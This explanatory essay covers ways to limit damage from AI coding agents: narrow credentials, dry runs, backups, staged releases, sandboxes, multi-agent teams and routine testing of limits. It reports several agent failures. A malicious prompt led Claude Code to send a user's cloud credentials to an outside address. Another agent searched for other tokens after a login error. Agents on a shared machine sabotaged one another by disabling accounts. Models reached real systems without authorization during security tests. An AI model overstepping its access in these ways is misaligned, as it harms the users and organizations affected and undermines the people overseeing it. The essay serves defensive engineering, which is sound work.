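Credentials determine what an agent can do to systems outside the sandbox. OWASP recommends temporary credentials that cover only the current task, and no access to production credentials. In February 2026, one of Anthropic's researchers tested what could happen without such limits by tricking an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier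 that looks for actions the user didn't request is little help here, because the request came from the user. Blocking the agent's access to the credentials file would prevent this attack.

A credential meant to be narrow fails to limit an agent if it permits more than people think, as PocketOS's domain token did, or if the agent finds a broader one. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent that hit a login error began searching settings and files for other tokens. Read-only access prevents deletion, but an agent that can read customers' addresses can still leak them.

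For commands that must touch real data, engineers can ask for a dry run, in which a program lists what it would do without doing it. A dry run of the September script could have listed 55,550 files for deletion, even though the old mirror held only 7,332. The list prevents harm only if a person or program compares it with what should happen and stops the real run when the two differ. The dry run itself must also be harmless, unlike the check that emptied the production database in the July accident.

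If everything else fails, a backup limits the loss to the work done since the last copy and the time needed to restore the data. This protection depends on the agent being unable to delete the backup with the same access it uses for the data, as it could at PocketOS. Backups also fail when damage goes unnoticed for too long. If a fault has been altering records for 30 days and the shop keeps copies for only 14, every copy contains the damage.

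### Limits on the finished change

Once a change has passed review, its size affects how easily engineers can undo it. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends small, self-contained changes for this reason. If a release contains 20 changes and something breaks, engineers have to find the faulty one or undo the 19 good ones too. A small change can still do a lot of harm, as the two-line discount fix did.

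Engineers can also put new code behind a feature flag, a setting that switches between the old behavior and the new. If the new code causes trouble, they can turn it off within seconds without deploying anything. This shortens the harm, but switching a flag is itself a change that can go wrong. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites, reported that on December 5, 2025 its network failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* traces the outage to a killswitch, a flag for turning something off quickly, that triggered a bug across the network. Engineers should therefore test the "off" position too.

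In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a few users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fault would cost a large retailer $10,000 a minute at full traffic, and engineers take 30 minutes to find and reverse it. The loss is $300,000 if every customer gets the new version at once, but $3,000 if only 1% do.

That calculation assumes that engineers find the fault just as quickly at 1% of traffic, even though there are only 1% as many failures to notice. If they notice only after a fixed number of complaints, they will take 100 times as long, or 50 hours, and the loss will again be $300,000. Engineers can avoid this delay by measuring the new version's error rate separately. In Google's example, a new version that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point, which is easy to miss, whereas its own 20%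 error rate is obvious.

The first stage also has to last long enough for the fault to appear. The discount error cost the shop $4,000 a day and took three days to find. If only 1% of customers had had the new version for those three days, the loss would have been about $120. If the shop had released it to everyone after one day with no sign of trouble, the loss would have been $8,040. Small companies learn less from each stage, because at 1% only two of the 200 customers who use SPRING each day would have the new version. Google adds that performance problems often appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour can miss them.

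After two large outages in late 2025, Cloudflare began releasing most changes to its settings in stages, with automatic rollback to the previous version. In one of its main systems, changes now go first to the part that serves free customers. This reduces the total expected loss by exposing free customers to more of the risk, some of whom may depend on their websites as much as paying customers do.

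Rollback limits how long a fault lasts, but it can fail if the old version can't read data the new version wrote. Engineers can also lose access to the tools they need to roll back. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products, so an outage could block the people trying to end it. The company has built backup ways to get authorization for 18 key services.

### Harm that a staged release doesn't contain

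The retailer's loss fell to $3,000 because the harm was proportional to the number of customers and ended with the rollback. Harm from corrupted data, leaked secrets or messages to other people may not be proportional to the number of customers, may continue after a rollback, or both.

If the new version leaks the password to the customer database, an attacker needs only one request to get it, whether 1% or 100% of customers have the new version. Rolling back doesn't undo the leak. The company can replace the password, but it can't take back records the attacker has already copied.

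Corrupted data can spread even when few customers use the new version, because both versions usually share a database. Suppose the new version records more units of a product than the shop has. The old version reads the wrong number and sells items that aren't in stock. Rolling back the new version doesn't correct the number, and the shop may already have used it to decide how much to order. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the new version write to a separate copy of the database until they have compared its results with the old version's.

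Sending an email to 1% of customers first limits how many people receive a mistake, but nobody can unsend those messages. Even one message can do harm if it gives a supplier the wrong bank details. Some teams therefore require a person to approve each message before it is sent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who configured Claude Code's auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails by itself. Companies can also hold outgoing messages for a few minutes, which helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

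### What limits cost

Cloudflare's work on its outages took more than two quarters. The Pragmatic Engineer suggests that staging every change to the network's settings could take months, and the December outage came before Cloudflare had finished doing so. A small company has much cheaper options. If backups cost the shop $5,000 a year, they would be worth buying even at the lower of its two estimates, one deletion per million tasks, because its average loss without them would be $25,000 a year.

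Sandboxes also make agents less useful. Anthropic calls them "safe but high-maintenance", because engineers must configure each new ability, and work that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Isolation can also hide problems. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, where companies' security software couldn't monitor activity. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help fix it.

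People switch off limits that get in their way. Suppose a strict sandbox prevents 99% of the average loss, but engineers turn it off for 10% of tasks. About 11% of the loss remains, nearly all of it from those tasks. A looser sandbox that prevents 90% and always stays on leaves 10%. The real difference is probably larger, because engineers are most likely to turn off a sandbox when the agent needs to reach something important.

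Teams can make this less tempting by blocking only what they almost never need. Vorwerck reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and its contents, and leave the rest to the classifier. At the payroll company Gusto, an engineer who usually relies on auto mode checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. That leaves a tired person as the last protection where mistakes do the most damage, so the narrow credentials Gusto also uses still matter.

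### What changes when many agents work at once?

Limiting the damage each agent can do doesn't by itself keep the team's total damage low. If each of 50 agents can do $10,000 of damage, together they can do $500,000. Agents that share a model are more likely than people to make the same mistake at the same time. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch. In another, agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. Each request was harmless alone, so the useful limit would have been on the team's total number of requests.

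The largest example is a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) explains that each agent had its own sandbox on a separate virtual machine, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second system reviewed the agents' actions afterward. Anthropic combined these measures because it considers none of them enough alone to contain a team.

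The separate machines also kept agents from running out of memory, disk space or processing power. When agents shared one machine, these shortages forced more than half of the runs with 100 agents to stop or restart. But all 1,000 agents still shared a database and a codebase, and a sandbox can't protect what the agents inside it have permission to change. The codebase was unusually well protected because a computer could check every proof, whereas most companies have no such check for a discount rule.

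Sharing a machine is dangerous when agents have conflicting instructions. Anthropic had three agents convert the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, agents began sabotaging the others, sometimes by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but the damage done before the truce could still have mattered in a real system. The agents had administrator rights on the machine. Narrower credentials would have kept them from locking one another out, but not from spoiling one another's work.

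Separate copies of the codebase don't prevent every conflict. Hall (2026) points out in *AI agent collisions* that one developer can change how a component works while another writes code that relies on the old version. The conflict may appear only when someone combines the changes, and agents can create such conflicts faster than people do.

More agents also make it harder to keep releases small. Google strongly advises testing one new version at a time, because overlapping trials make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. If each trial takes two hours, a company can run 12 a day without overlap. If its agents produce 100 changes a day, it would have to either put about eight in each release or overlap the trials. Cloudflare often overlaps its releases and started more than 50 in one week on a single system.

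Rules about the order of actions can help where agents share something. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that groups got worse results in all four simulated settings when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. In a group food order, stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. A company could similarly stop an agent from merging until it has tested its change with everyone else's latest work.

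### Is the limit itself an untested assumption?

One objection is that a limit only replaces one unknown probability with another. The shop no longer has to estimate how often its agent will try to delete the order history, but it now has to trust that the backup will work. PocketOS also had reasons to trust its backups. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, so it is hard to know how far to trust a sandbox.

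Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't identify it until August.

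The objection has a large effect on the numbers. Let f be the chance that the backup fails when the shop needs it, and D the loss if it does. The average cost of a deletion is then:

(1 − f) × K + f × D

With K at $10,000, D at $5 million and f at 1%, that comes to about $60,000. Most of it is from the one case in 100 where the backup fails and the loss exceeds the $10,000 ceiling.

Engineers can test a limit without waiting for an agent to misbehave. They can try to load a web page from inside a sandbox that should be offline, which would probably have exposed the mistake in Anthropic's security tests. An agent might attempt a disastrous deletion only once in a million tasks, but engineers can test the limit every night by using the agent's credentials to try to delete a dummy backup. They can also rehearse emergency procedures, as Cloudflare did with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026.

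Suppose the shop does this for a year, restoring a backup each time, and the limit never fails. The rule of three then puts f below about 0.8%, so a deletion would cost at most about $51,000 on average. The shop's 1,000 clean tasks put the chance of a deletion below 0.3% per task, so the average loss is at most about $150 a task, less than the $300 the agent saves. The same 1,000 tasks were almost useless for bounding the loss when a deletion was certain to cost $5 million.

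An average loss doesn't show the chance of a ruinous one. If both rates were as high as the evidence allows, the shop would have about a 12% chance each year of permanently losing its order history. A second backup that passed the same tests would reduce that to about one in 1,000, provided the two backups failed independently. They wouldn't if one administrator's password could delete both, so the shop should keep the second backup with a different company and under a different password.

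The tests cover only the routes around a limit that engineers think to try, and Anthropic warns that more capable models are better at finding unexpected ones. Settings also change, and an access token added after a test can undo a limit that passed it. Repeating the tests automatically catches many such changes, but a new model or tool also calls for another search for untested routes.
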